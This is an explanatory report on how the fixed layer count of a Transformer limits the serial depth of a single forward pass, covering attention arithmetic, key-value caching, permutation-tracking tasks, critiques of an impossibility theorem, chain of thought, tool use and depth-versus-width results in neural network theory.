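# Computational depth in Transformers: how a fixed number of layers limits a single forward pass

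## How a Transformer computes one token

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a text, through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and nearly all large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now use some form of it. The layers run in order, and each can build only on the results of the layers below it. A large model has roughly a hundred layers. The number of layers limits how many steps of computation can build on one another before the model produces a word. The length of such a chain of steps is usually called computational depth.

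A Transformer does a great deal of arithmetic for each token, and more as the text gets longer, but the number of layers it applies in sequence stays fixed. Following one short prompt through the model helps distinguish these two quantities.

### From a prompt to a prediction

Before a Transformer can process the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The original English–German model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. If each word here is one token, the model receives eight. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The length of that list, called the model's width, was 512 in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues and can reach the tens of thousands in large models, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*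 (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model also adds to each vector a pattern of numbers that encodes the token's place in the sequence, since the original design has no other way to make use of word order.

Eight vectors now enter the bottom layer. A layer, also known as a block, is an attention step followed by a feed-forward step.

Attention moves information between tokens. At each position, the model computes three vectors from the current one: a query, a key and a value. To score one position against another, it multiplies the first position's query by the second's key entry by entry and adds up the products. It divides each score by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key, and a function called softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the values. The full formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries,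 keys and values of all positions. A mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so its weight is zero. The vector at "is" can therefore use information from "Dallas", "state" and "capital", but the vector at "capital" can't use information from "Dallas", which comes after it. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel (eight in the original model), and each head can draw on different positions.

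The feed-forward step processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix of learned weights to get a longer vector (2,048 numbers instead of 512 in the original Transformer), sets the negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the starting length. A layer uses the same two matrices for every position and can process all positions at the same time.

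Each step adds its output to the running vector, through a residual connection, rather than replacing the vector. Apart from some rescaling, the vector at a position after any given layer is the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which layers communicate, since whatever one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it out. A layer cannot use what later layers will add.

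After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "is" by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A good model gives "Austin" a high probability. A forward pass is one complete run from the lookup table to these probabilities.

Elhage and colleagues consider a Transformer with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one. That is enough to learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but not to get from "is" to a city in Texas. In a real model, the Dallas prompt takes at least two steps, one of which needs the result of the other. Anthropic's researchers traced this prompt inside a Claude model, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* describes. Features that represent Texas became active first, and the model then used them to reach Austin. When the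 researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the output changed to Sacramento. This change would be unexpected if the model had simply stored the whole phrase with its answer, so the experiment is good evidence that the model used the intermediate result. The order of layers also matters, because the model needs the state to look up its capital and so must do that lookup in a later layer than the step that finds Texas.

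### One token at a time

A forward pass yields probabilities for the next token. To write a longer text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The naive way of doing this repeats all the arithmetic on the earlier tokens every time. According to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, the computation needed to generate n tokens this way grows as n² in the feed-forward steps and n³ in attention.

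A key-value cache avoids this repeated work. The mask stops earlier tokens from receiving anything from later ones, so the keys and values at an earlier position never change after the model has computed them, and the system stores them. Each new token computes only its own query, key and value at each layer, and compares its query with the stored keys. The number of comparisons then grows as n for each new token and n² for a whole text of n tokens. The cache takes up memory, however. For Llama 2 13B, whose weights fill 26 gigabytes, the cache for a single text of 8,192 tokens takes another 6.7 gigabytes.

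The cache preserves much of the earlier computation, but a model can continue working on it only in a restricted sense. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that only the layers above a given layer can use the state it left in the cache. A half-finished result from layer 60 never goes back to layer 1 for another sixty layers of processing. In standard generation, only the newly chosen token returns to the bottom of the stack.

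Before it answers, a model can write intermediate results as ordinary tokens, called its chain of thought. Each token becomes input to the next pass, so the model can continue reasoning from where the previous pass left off.

### Total work and serial depth

Computer scientists who study parallel machines measure a computation's work and depth separately. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions: work is the total number of operations, and depth is the length of the longest sequential chain among them. Extra processors can share the work but cannot shorten the chain, so depth sets a minimum running time however much hardware is available. The terms total work and serial depth distinguish these measures from other meanings of "size" and "depth" in neural networks.

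Here is a list of eight numbers:

4, 8, 6, 7, 3, 1, 2, 5

The first task is to add them up. Going from left to right gives 12, 18, 25, 28, 29, 31 and 36, which is seven additions, each waiting for the one before. But four people could add neighbouring pairs at once and get 12, 13, 4 and 7. Two of them could then add those in pairs to get 25 and 11, and one more addition gives 36. That is still seven additions, but the serial depth has dropped from seven to three. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2009) draw the same comparison for eight numbers. The saving grows quickly with the length of the list. In *Data Parallel Algorithms*, Hillis and Steele (1986) ran this tree-shaped sum on a machine with 65,536 processors, where adding 65,536 numbers took only 16 rounds and about 200 microseconds.

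The second task uses the same list as a set of directions. Each number gives the position of the next read, starting from the first place, and the answer is the seventh number read. The first place holds 4, the fourth holds 7, the seventh holds 2, the second holds 8, the eighth holds 5, the fifth holds 3, and the third holds 6, so the answer is 6. This also takes seven operations, but there is no obvious way to do them in parallel, because the position of each read depends on the result of the one before. Following n such directions seems to need n steps in a row.

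A task that looks strictly sequential may take far fewer steps when done in parallel. Hillis and Steele found this for following a chain of pointers through a computer's memory, which they had expected to require one step per hop. In the first round, every place in the chain works out where two hops from it lead. In the next, every place uses those answers to work out where four hops lead, and the distance doubles each round. With 1,024 places, ten rounds are enough to follow 1,024 hops. The total work rises about tenfold, because all 1,024 places are busy in every round, most of them on hops that the task doesn't need. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the chain, and a million hops take about twenty.

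### The cup-tracking problem

A shell game is a cleaner test of the same kind. Five cups stand in a row, with the letters A to E on their undersides. Someone rearranges them repeatedly, and the task is to give the final order. Each rearrangement refers only to places in the row. In the notation of *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025), 42315 means that the cup in the first place goes to the fourth, the cup in the fourth goes to the first, and the others stay. The first two rows of moves below come from that paper, and the third is added here.

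| Rearrangement | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 42315 | D B C A E |
| 12534 | D B A E C |
| 35142 | A C D E B |

The second instruction moves whichever cup is in third place to fifth place. To know that this cup is C, you need the order of the cups after the first instruction. The order of the instructions also matters. Applying 12534 before 42315 gives E B D A C, instead of the D B A E C in the table. Numbers in a sum, by contrast, can be added in any order.

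Mathematicians call this composing permutations of five objects. A permutation is a rearrangement, and five objects have 120 of them. Composing two permutations means carrying out one after the other, which always gives another permutation. The three moves in the table combine into 15234. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) presents the problem as a document of instructions to swap numbered balls, followed by the question of where ball 5 ends up. It shows the same structure in less artificial settings, such as a Python program that swaps entries of a list, a chess game recorded only as pairs of squares, or a story in which Alice and Carl trade coins. Li and colleagues, citing a result by the computer scientist David Barrington, add that many other tasks that involve tracking a changing state can be translated into permutations of five or more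 objects. The cups are therefore a reasonable stand-in for a large family of problems.

*Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026), which studies models that watch video of the game, treats it formally as the five-object permutation problem. The cups must look alike, because if each has its own appearance, a model can match the cups in the last frame to those in the first and ignore everything in between, which reduces the problem to a visual search.

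*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) reports that language models usually read a single event correctly but have trouble tracking state, because the state after each event depends on all the events before it. The study gave ten models five documents, each describing 1,000 room swaps. Three models solved all five by reasoning alone, and five solved at most one.

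### The fixed stack

In the cup example, every extra rearrangement adds tokens to the prompt, so the model processes more positions and does more total work, but the chain of dependent steps does not get longer. Information moves between positions only through attention, and the result of an attention step can feed only what lies further up the stack. A path from the first rearrangement to the final prediction can therefore cross at most L layers, where L is the layer count, whether the prompt holds three rearrangements or three thousand. In circuit terms, *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper, and that the way to add depth is to produce a token and feed it back in.

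Vaswani and colleagues deliberately designed the Transformer to avoid the sequential computation of earlier recurrent networks. Those networks carry a state from each word to the next, so the number of sequential operations in one layer grows in proportion to the length of the text. In an attention layer, that number is constant. This let the designers train on all the positions of a text at once, which was a large part of the appeal, but it also removed the step-by-step chain that would have suited the cups. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes the result as a trade-off in which Transformers can do vast parallel computation but only limited serial computation, except through chain of thought.

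This report examines the claim that a forward pass in a standard Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the number of steps it can chain together does not increase when the problem gets harder. In some newer designs, the number of layers may not be fixed. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model repeats layers within a pass. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this, and put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model.

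## How much computation one token can receive

The amount of arithmetic in a forward pass depends on the layer count L, the width d, and the context length T, which is the number of tokens the model reads.

### The arithmetic behind one token

Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes about two operations per matrix entry, a multiplication and an addition, and these products make up most of a Transformer's computation. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, lists the matrices in a typical layer and counts the operations they require in training. Training takes three times as many operations as the forward pass alone, so the figures here are a third of the chapter's. They assume a feed-forward step with three matrices, as in many current models (the original Transformer had two), and an inner vector four times as long as the hidden state.

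Suppose the keys and values of the earlier tokens are cached and one new token arrives. In each layer, the feed-forward step multiplies by three d × 4d matrices, which takes 24d² operations. Attention multiplies by four d × d matrices, one each for the query, key, value and output, which takes 8d². It then compares the new query with T keys and averages T values. Each key and value has d numbers, so this takes 4Td.

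| Part of the computation | One new token | A whole prompt of T tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward step, per layer | 24d² | 24Td² |
| Attention matrices, per layer | 8d² | 8Td² |
| Comparing and averaging, per layer | 4Td | 4T²d |
| All L layers | L(32d² + 4Td) | L(32Td² + 4T²d) |

For a whole prompt, the comparison term grows with the square of the length, because every token compares itself with every other. This is the well-known quadratic cost of full attention. (The figure includes the pairs that the mask then cancels. Skipping them would halve the term.)

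In a model with 100 layers and a width of 8,192, processing one new token at a context of 1,000 tokens takes about 215 billion operations to multiply by the weight matrices and 3 billion to compare the token with earlier ones. At a million tokens, the matrices still take 215 billion operations, but the comparisons take 3.3 trillion, so the total is 16 times higher. The two parts are equal when the context length is 8 times the width (T = 8d), which is about 65,000 tokens for this model.

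A Transformer does more computation per token as the text gets longer. The part that grows is 1.5% of the total at 1,000 tokens, so the common claim that computation per token is constant is nearly true for short texts but badly wrong for long ones.

Some designs reduce the computation and memory that attention needs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of DeepSeek's models, treats attention as the main bottleneck at extreme lengths and describes two versions that need less computation. Compressed sparse attention merges the keys and values of every few tokens into one entry, and each query reads only a limited number of those entries, along with a small window of nearby tokens. Heavily compressed attention merges many more tokens into each entry, and each query reads all the entries. According to the reference note *deepseek v4 pro*, the larger model merges 4 tokens per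 entry and reads the best 1,024 entries in the sparse layers, and merges 128 tokens per entry in the heavily compressed ones. At the end of a million-token text, a query averages about 1,000 values in a sparse layer and about 7,800 in a heavily compressed one, compared with a million under full attention. The number of values averaged in the sparse layers no longer grows with T, although selecting the best entries still requires some lighter scoring that does. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* puts the cache at roughly 2% of the size that an established older design would need.

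A mixture-of-experts model limits the computation in the feed-forward step by giving each layer a set of alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sending each token to only a few of them, typically two. The model can have many times more weights for about the same arithmetic, because the computation depends on how many experts a token uses, not on how many exist. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, most of which are unused for any given token.

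Neither technique adds a layer. The experts work side by side, and sparse attention only shortens the list of states that a layer reads.

### Which hidden states can reach the last prediction

Let h(t, ℓ) be the hidden state of token t after layer ℓ, and let h(t, 0) be the token's vector from the lookup table. Layer ℓ computes h(t, ℓ) from the previous layer's states at position t and all earlier positions, h(1, ℓ−1), h(2, ℓ−1), …, h(t, ℓ−1).

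The prediction of the next token depends on the text only through h(T, L), the top state at the last position. That state draws on all T states at layer L−1, which draw on the states at layer L−2, and so on down to the lookup table. Every state below the top layer can therefore contribute, but the top states of earlier tokens cannot, because no layer above reads them. Counting the lookup vectors, L × T + 1 states can contribute. Wang and colleagues give the same kind of limit for any single state h(t, ℓ), which can reach only states below layer ℓ at earlier positions, on the order of t × ℓ of them.

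Even a state that can contribute to the final output may contribute very little. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that altering one earlier token changes the final output by at most C(ln T)^(L−1)/T, where T is the number of tokens, L is the number of layers, and C depends on the model but not on the text. In a fixed model the attention scores stay within some range, so softmax gives each position a weight of at most a constant divided by the number of positions. Each layer after the first multiplies the bound by another ln T. The influence of a single token approaches zero as T grows, but the bound is too loose to limit it at ordinary lengths. For 100 layers and 1,000 tokens, the factor (ln T)^(L−1) alone is about 10⁸³.

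### Why the chain stops at L layers

A layer step is one application of one layer at one position. No chain of dependent layer steps leading to h(t, ℓ) is longer than ℓ. The proof is by induction on ℓ.

A state at layer ℓ has at most ℓ sequential steps behind it, which can be shown by induction. At layer 0, the lookup table turns each token into a vector without using any other token, so there are no steps to count. Suppose the claim holds at layer ℓ−1 for every position. Layer ℓ computes h(t, ℓ) in one step from states at layer ℓ−1, each with at most ℓ−1 steps behind it, so h(t, ℓ) has at most ℓ. The claim therefore holds at every layer, and the prediction has at most L steps behind it. This limit doesn't depend on the position t, so it is the same for a sentence and a novel. The model reaches the limit, because the path straight up through a single position has exactly L steps.

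Each layer consists of smaller operations, some of which take longer on longer texts. Summing T weighted values takes about log₂T rounds even when the additions are arranged in a tree, so depth counted in single additions grows slowly with length. Theorists often use circuits whose gates accept any number of inputs, which compute such a sum in one step.

In a Transformer, information moves up one layer each time it moves right to another token, as from h(1, 0) to h(2, 1) to h(3, 2). In the cup-tracking problem, a recurrent network can start each rearrangement from the order left by the one before. A Transformer with 100 layers that works this way reaches its top layer at token 101, so it can't apply any later rearrangements this way. The distance of each move doesn't matter, because a single attention step can carry information from token 1 to token 1,000.

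Under the same rule, a shallow layer of a later token cannot read a deep state of an earlier one. The state h(1, 60) holds sixty layers of work on the first token, which might be useful to layer 3 of the second token. But layer 3 computes its keys and values from layer-2 states, using matrices that were trained on such states. During training, the computer runs layer 3 at all positions together before it starts layer 4, so h(1, 60) does not exist yet when layer 3 would need it. It does exist during generation, and Wang and colleagues note that the restriction has no benefit at that stage, because tokens are generated one at a time anyway. The restriction remains because parallel training depends on it.

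*Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) measured how this limit affects small models. In one task, the model had to work out its position on a grid after reading 100 instructions to step forward, turn left or turn right. A Transformer can keep track of its position and direction in a hidden state, but each update moves that information up a layer. After training on 10,000 sequences, the model was right 68% of the time. On short programs of 100 statements with three variables, a four-layer model scored 33.7%, and doubling the layers raised that only to 47.4%. The small gain fits this explanation, since eight layers are still far fewer than 100 statements. A variant in which every layer could read a blend of all layers' states from earlier tokens scored 100% on the grid and 99.1% on the programs.

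### A worked example

Take a model with 100 layers that reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

| Task | Hidden states that can contribute | Longest possible chain of layer steps |
|---|---|---|
| Read 1,000 tokens and predict the next | about 100,000 | 100 |
| Read 1,000,000 tokens and predict the next | about 100 million | 100 |
| Read 1,000 tokens, then write 1,000 more | about 200,000 | 100,000 |

In the second row, the prompt is a thousand times longer, so the model has a thousand times as many partial results to draw on. It computes them all in parallel, so the chain of sequential steps stays the same length. Adding filler tokens, which have no useful content, would similarly increase parallel computation without lengthening the chain.

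When a model writes, each pass builds on the tokens produced by earlier passes, so the possible depth of computation grows with each token. If one pass is 100 layer steps deep, the first new token has 100 steps behind it, the second can have 200, and the thousandth can have 100,000. These are upper limits, and a model that writes 1,000 tokens of pleasantries does not use the added depth.

The chain is also limited by how much information each token can carry. Wang and colleagues point out that a token can carry at most log₂|V| bits, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is about 17 bits, while the hidden state that produced the token holds thousands of numbers.

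### Sikka and Sikka's time bound

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, base a much stronger claim on the arithmetic count. They argue that, because attention over N tokens takes on the order of N²·d operations regardless of the tokens' content, a model cannot carry out a computation that needs more steps. By their theorem, if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n is smaller than N, a language model or an agent built on one will unavoidably hallucinate in its response. The proof rests on the time-hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), by which a computer with more time can solve some problems that it cannot solve with less. A corollary is that one agent cannot reliably check another's work on such tasks.

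The paper drew little notice until *Wired* covered it. In *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, Landymore quotes Vishal Sikka, one of the paper's two authors and a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, as saying of AI agents, "There is no way they can be reliable."

The premise holds for a single pass, since no prediction can depend on more arithmetic than the pass contains. But the amount of computation available is much larger than N²·d. Sikka and Sikka themselves report that Llama-3.2-3B always runs 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, for which N²·d is less than a million. The measured figure is about two operations per token for each of the model's 3.2 billion weights, which matches the matrix terms in the first table. Those terms dominate until the text is tens of thousands of tokens long.

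For the example model with 100 layers and a width of 8,192, a task of exactly n³ steps exceeds the budget of a single pass only when n is above about 3.3 million, which requires an even longer prompt. Matrix multiplication, one of the paper's examples, doesn't fit the theorem well either. Two n × n matrices have 2n² entries, so a prompt that spells them out has a length N of at least 2n² tokens. N² is therefore at least 4n⁴, which is more than the n³ steps of the schoolbook method.

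An exponential task of 2ⁿ steps needs more than the 218 trillion operations that the example model performs on a 1,000-token prompt once n reaches 48. Sikka and Sikka use the example of checking that a proposed travelling-salesman tour of n cities is the shortest one. Comparing it with every other tour means looking at about 10¹⁷ routes for 20 cities. But the Held–Karp algorithm of 1962 finds the exact answer in roughly n²·2ⁿ steps, or about 400 million for 20 cities, which is well under 1% of the operations Llama performed on those 17 tokens. A shortage of arithmetic therefore isn't what stops Llama from running the algorithm in one pass.

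Depth usually limits a forward pass more than the total number of operations does. Tracking five cups through 1,000 rearrangements takes a few thousand elementary moves, a negligible share of the operations in one pass. But a 100-layer model that applies the rearrangements one after another, one per layer, can complete only 100 of them.

### Repeated passes

The theorem limits the computation in one pass, but its conclusion covers everything the model writes. Each token of an answer takes another pass, so an answer of m tokens can use about m times as much computation as one pass. The paper's first example is a request to list every string of k tokens from a set of n. The list is exponentially long, but the available computation grows with it, so the obstacle is the length of the output. For k = 20 and a set of two tokens, the full list is about 21 million tokens long. Sikka and Sikka say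 the model cannot even work out how many such strings exist, but the answer is nᵏ, which doesn't require producing the list.

Earlier theory conflicts more directly with the theorem. Qiao and colleagues cite a proof that Transformers with a chain of thought can solve any problem solvable in polynomial time, including cubic time, provided their numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the input. But such proofs build a different Transformer for each maximum input length. Qiao and colleagues show that one fixed Transformer with finite precision fails on arithmetic expressions of unlimited length, even with a chain of thought, because rounding makes its position codes repeat and turns small attention weights into zero. So something like the conclusion of Sikka and Sikka does hold for a single model when input length is unlimited, but the cause is limited precision rather than limited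 computation time.

They doubt that reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer, escape this limit. Their first reason is that each reasoning step is still a single pass with the same budget, and the task may need more than that in one step. This argument is weak, because the purpose of written reasoning is to break a task into steps that each fit. Their second reason, that the token allowance is far too small for many tasks, is sound. They cite a study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, so writing them all out takes more than a million tokens.

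Experiments show that extra passes help on problems of moderate size. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 32 billion weights on the same maths problems. The models either had to answer at once, within 32 or 64 tokens, or could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. The weights and the work per pass were the same, so the difference came from the additional passes and what the models wrote in them. The direct answers could also take several passes, since an answer of m tokens takes m passes.

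Other evidence is less favourable. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) compared models with ordinary programs written for the same tasks. The longer a program took to run, the less often the models succeeded, and in most cases they also did worse on the tasks where they reasoned for longer. The paper takes this as a sign that extra reasoning time will not overcome the models' limits. The correlation does not establish this, because harder tasks would lead to both longer reasoning and more failures even if the reasoning helped. It is fair evidence, though, that longer reasoning does not fully make up for the longer computation a task requires.

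### Outside tools

A model that can run programs doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, compare the number of tokens a computation takes in text and in code. To check every number up to ten million in text, a model must write something about each one. In Python, it can write a loop of a few dozen tokens, and checking a billion numbers takes no more. So for any token budget, some problems are too long to reason through in text but easy to solve with a program. The Towers of Hanoi is one, since a few lines of code can print all the moves. The program runs on an ordinary processor, so the model's layers don't limit how many serial steps it can take.

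Sikka and Sikka concede that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and mention hybrid systems as a way around the limits. This is hard to reconcile with a theorem that covers agents, because most agents call one model repeatedly with a memory between calls. Ten such calls add as much depth as calling ten copies of the model in a row.

Qiao and colleagues prove that a loop of this kind, unlike the single model, can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Their agent has a memory, simple tools for reading and writing it, and Transformers of fixed depth that choose each step and carry it out. They also tested the idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. The single model was given the whole expression and could reason in text. The agent picked one operator at a time and computed that step,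 and a tool replaced the operands with the result. The tools did no arithmetic and gave no feedback. At 30 operators, the agent was ahead by 23, 18 and 35 percentage points on three models. On short expressions it sometimes did worse, because each additional call is another chance to make a mistake. With GLM4.5-air, the single model made 352 errors in total and the agent made 216, of which 90 were outputs that were too long or in the wrong format.

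*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how total input and the number of calls grow when a program around the model manages its memory, tools and calls. On a chain of n dependent steps, total input grows in proportion to n if each call receives only what its step needs, but as n² if each call replays the full history. If nothing tells the agent whether a step was right, it must repeat each step often enough to be sure of it, so in the worst case the number of calls per step has to grow with the logarithm of the chain's length. A perfect check after every step removes this extra factor. This bears on the corollary about verification, because an agent that checks each step never has to check the whole solution at once. Checking one addition or one move of a disk takes almost no computation, while proving that a tour is the shortest may be as hard as finding it.

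### Worst cases and typical inputs

By the time-hierarchy theorem, some problems need more time than a given budget allows. The theorem does not identify which ones, so it cannot by itself show that scheduling or booking travel is among them. It also does not show how often a fast program goes wrong. The proof constructs a problem on which every faster program fails on at least some inputs, but such a program could still get nearly every input right.

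*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) raises the same issue about an earlier group of impossibility proofs, which also construct a problem to defeat every program. It cautions that such theorems need careful interpretation before they are applied in practice, since errors can be unavoidable in principle and still rare enough not to matter. It is harder to treat hallucinations as rare under Sikka and Sikka's definition, which also counts a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without carrying out the full computation. Under that definition, a model hallucinates when it recalls the product of two numbers from its training data.

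Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved that a Transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence once the prompt is long enough relative to the model's attention capacity. Kurtulush calculated that, for a 28-layer model with 7 billion weights, the prompt would need about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens. The same model answered only 23% of grade-school maths problems correctly without written reasoning, but those prompts were a few hundred tokens long, far too short for the theorem to apply.

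## What depth can represent that width cannot

Widening a model increases its total computation but not its serial depth, so it matters whether enough width can make up for missing layers. Mathematicians have studied this question longest in plain feed-forward networks, which have no attention. Each unit in these networks takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The original Transformer also uses this last operation, called ReLU, in its feed-forward step.

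### Adding functions and composing them

The graph of a ReLU network that takes one number and outputs one number is made of connected straight pieces. A single unit's graph has two, one flat and one sloping. The number of pieces is a rough measure of how complicated a function the network can compute.

Telgarsky (2015) proves in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* that adding piecewise linear functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, while composing them can multiply those numbers. Suppose f has 3 pieces and g has 4. Their sum bends only where f or g bends, so it has at most 7 pieces. The composition f(g(x)) can have 12, because each piece of g can cover all the inputs where f bends and so reproduce all 3 pieces of f. Units in the same layer can only be combined by a sum, so composing functions takes another layer.

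### The tent map

Telgarsky's example repeats one small function, the tent map. The tent map doubles x if x is at most ½ and gives 2(1 − x) if x is between ½ and 1. Its graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The function stretches the interval from 0 to 1 to twice its length and folds it in half, so 0.3 and 0.7 both map to 0.6. A second application takes 0.6 to 0.8, and a third takes 0.8 to 0.4.

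Three units, two in one layer and one in the next, can compute the tent as ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)). Each straight piece of the output covers the full range from 0 to 1, so applying the tent again folds every piece in the middle and doubles the number of pieces. Applying the tent ten times gives 1,024 pieces from 30 units. The same three units could also run ten times in a loop, so the extra depth requires no extra weights.

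A shallow network can't produce pieces at this rate. If no layer has more than m units, each unit sums at most m functions from the layer below, which multiplies the number of pieces by at most m, and its ReLU can at most double the result. Each layer therefore multiplies the count by at most 2m, and l layers give at most (2m)^l pieces. This bound grows polynomially with width when depth is fixed, and exponentially with depth when width is fixed.

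Telgarsky turns this count into an error rate by spacing 2^k points evenly along the interval and labeling them 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The tent repeated k times labels every point correctly. A function with p pieces splits the points into at most 2p runs and gives the same answer throughout each run. If there are far more points than runs, most points fall in runs with at least three alternating labels, and the function gets at least a third of those points wrong.

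For k = 43, which means about 8.8 trillion points, the bound works out as follows.

| Layers | Units per layer | Share of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 550 billion | at least 1/6 |
| 2 | up to 524,288 | at least 1/6 |
| 4 | up to 512 | at least 1/6 |
| 8 | up to 16 | at least 1/6 |
| 86 | 2 | none |

Depth has a very large advantage here only over networks with very few layers. At eight layers, the bound rules out only networks with 128 units or fewer, and the 86-layer network itself has 129.

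### The exact claim and its limits

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) gives the best-known form of the result. For every whole number k, there is a function that a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes exactly, while every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units is off by at least 1/64 on average. For comparison, a network that always output ½ would be off by ¼ on average.

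With k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and the theorem rules out every 20-layer network with up to about a million units. The theorem is much weaker for small k. Up to k = 12, the limit of 2^k units is lower than the deep network's unit count, so the theorem rules out only shallow networks that have fewer units than the deep one. It rules out shallow networks with more units only from k = 13, where the deep network has 4,402 layers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a sharper version, in which the deep network's layer count grows as the square of the shallow network's depth instead of the cube.

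The theorem provides one hard function for each k and does not apply to functions in general. Telgarsky shows that such functions are rare, since even the deep networks fail on most random labellings of a fairly small set of points, and leaves open which other functions need depth. The example is also steep, with a slope of 2^k after k repetitions, so a tiny change in the input can flip the answer, which is unusual for a practical task.

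*Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a different advantage of depth, found by Eldan and Shamir (2016). A network with two hidden layers can compute certain functions of many inputs at moderate width, but a network with one hidden layer needs a width that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### The lookup table

These results all limit the number of units, and without that limit they would be false. Any function of n yes/no inputs can be written as a table with 2^n rows, one for each possible input and its answer. A network can devote one unit to each row, with weights that make the unit output 1 when all n inputs match the row and 0 otherwise. The next layer then adds up the units whose rows have the answer 1. Two layers are therefore enough for any such function, however many steps an ordinary program would need. The universal approximation theorem gives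 a similar guarantee for continuous functions. *It's not that deep! (or is it?)* (2024), a seminar handout, gives the usual caveat that the two layers may have to be very wide.

The cup-tracking problem shows how wide a network would have to be to use a lookup table instead of depth. Each instruction is one of 120 rearrangements, so a table with a row for every possible sequence has 1.7 million rows for three instructions and about 10²⁰⁷⁹ for 1,000. At one weight per row, all the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cover 40 yes/no inputs, enough to encode only two tokens of text.

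A network can also use a small table many times. Suppose each layer looks up the current order of the cups together with the next instruction. The table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 rows, and 1,000 instructions take 1,000 layers. If each layer looks up two instructions at a time, the table grows to 1.7 million rows and the layers fall to 500. With three, the table has 207 million rows and the network still needs 334 layers. (For the cups, combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, like the tree-shaped sum, is far cheaper than any of these. Tables have the advantage that they work even for problems with no such structure.)

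A large enough lookup table can replace any amount of depth, so theorists usually compare only networks whose size grows at most polynomially with input length.

### Attention and the width threshold

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that, beyond six layers, how well a Transformer language model predicted text depended on its total number of weights, not on how they were split between depth and width. *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020) proposed that this happens because adding layers is so effective that a model soon reaches the limit of what its width can support.

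Separation rank measures how strongly a network can relate two halves of its input, A and B. A function's rank is the smallest number of terms that add up to it, where each term is a function of A times a function of B. For single numbers a and b, ab has rank 1, while (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² has rank 3. A function of rank 1 can't take into account whether A and B are consistent with each other.

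The proofs cover a simplified Transformer without softmax, ReLU or the rescaling between layers. Each layer multiplies three copies of the previous layer's states, used as query, key and value. The output is therefore a polynomial in the inputs, and its degree triples with each layer, reaching 3^L after L layers.

The behaviour changes at a depth of about log₃d layers, where d is the width:

- Below the threshold, the logarithm of the separation rank grows roughly as 3^L. The rank itself is then double-exponential in depth but only polynomial in width, so an extra layer is worth far more than extra width.
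- Above the threshold, the logarithm grows roughly as d × L, so doubling the depth and doubling the width help about equally.

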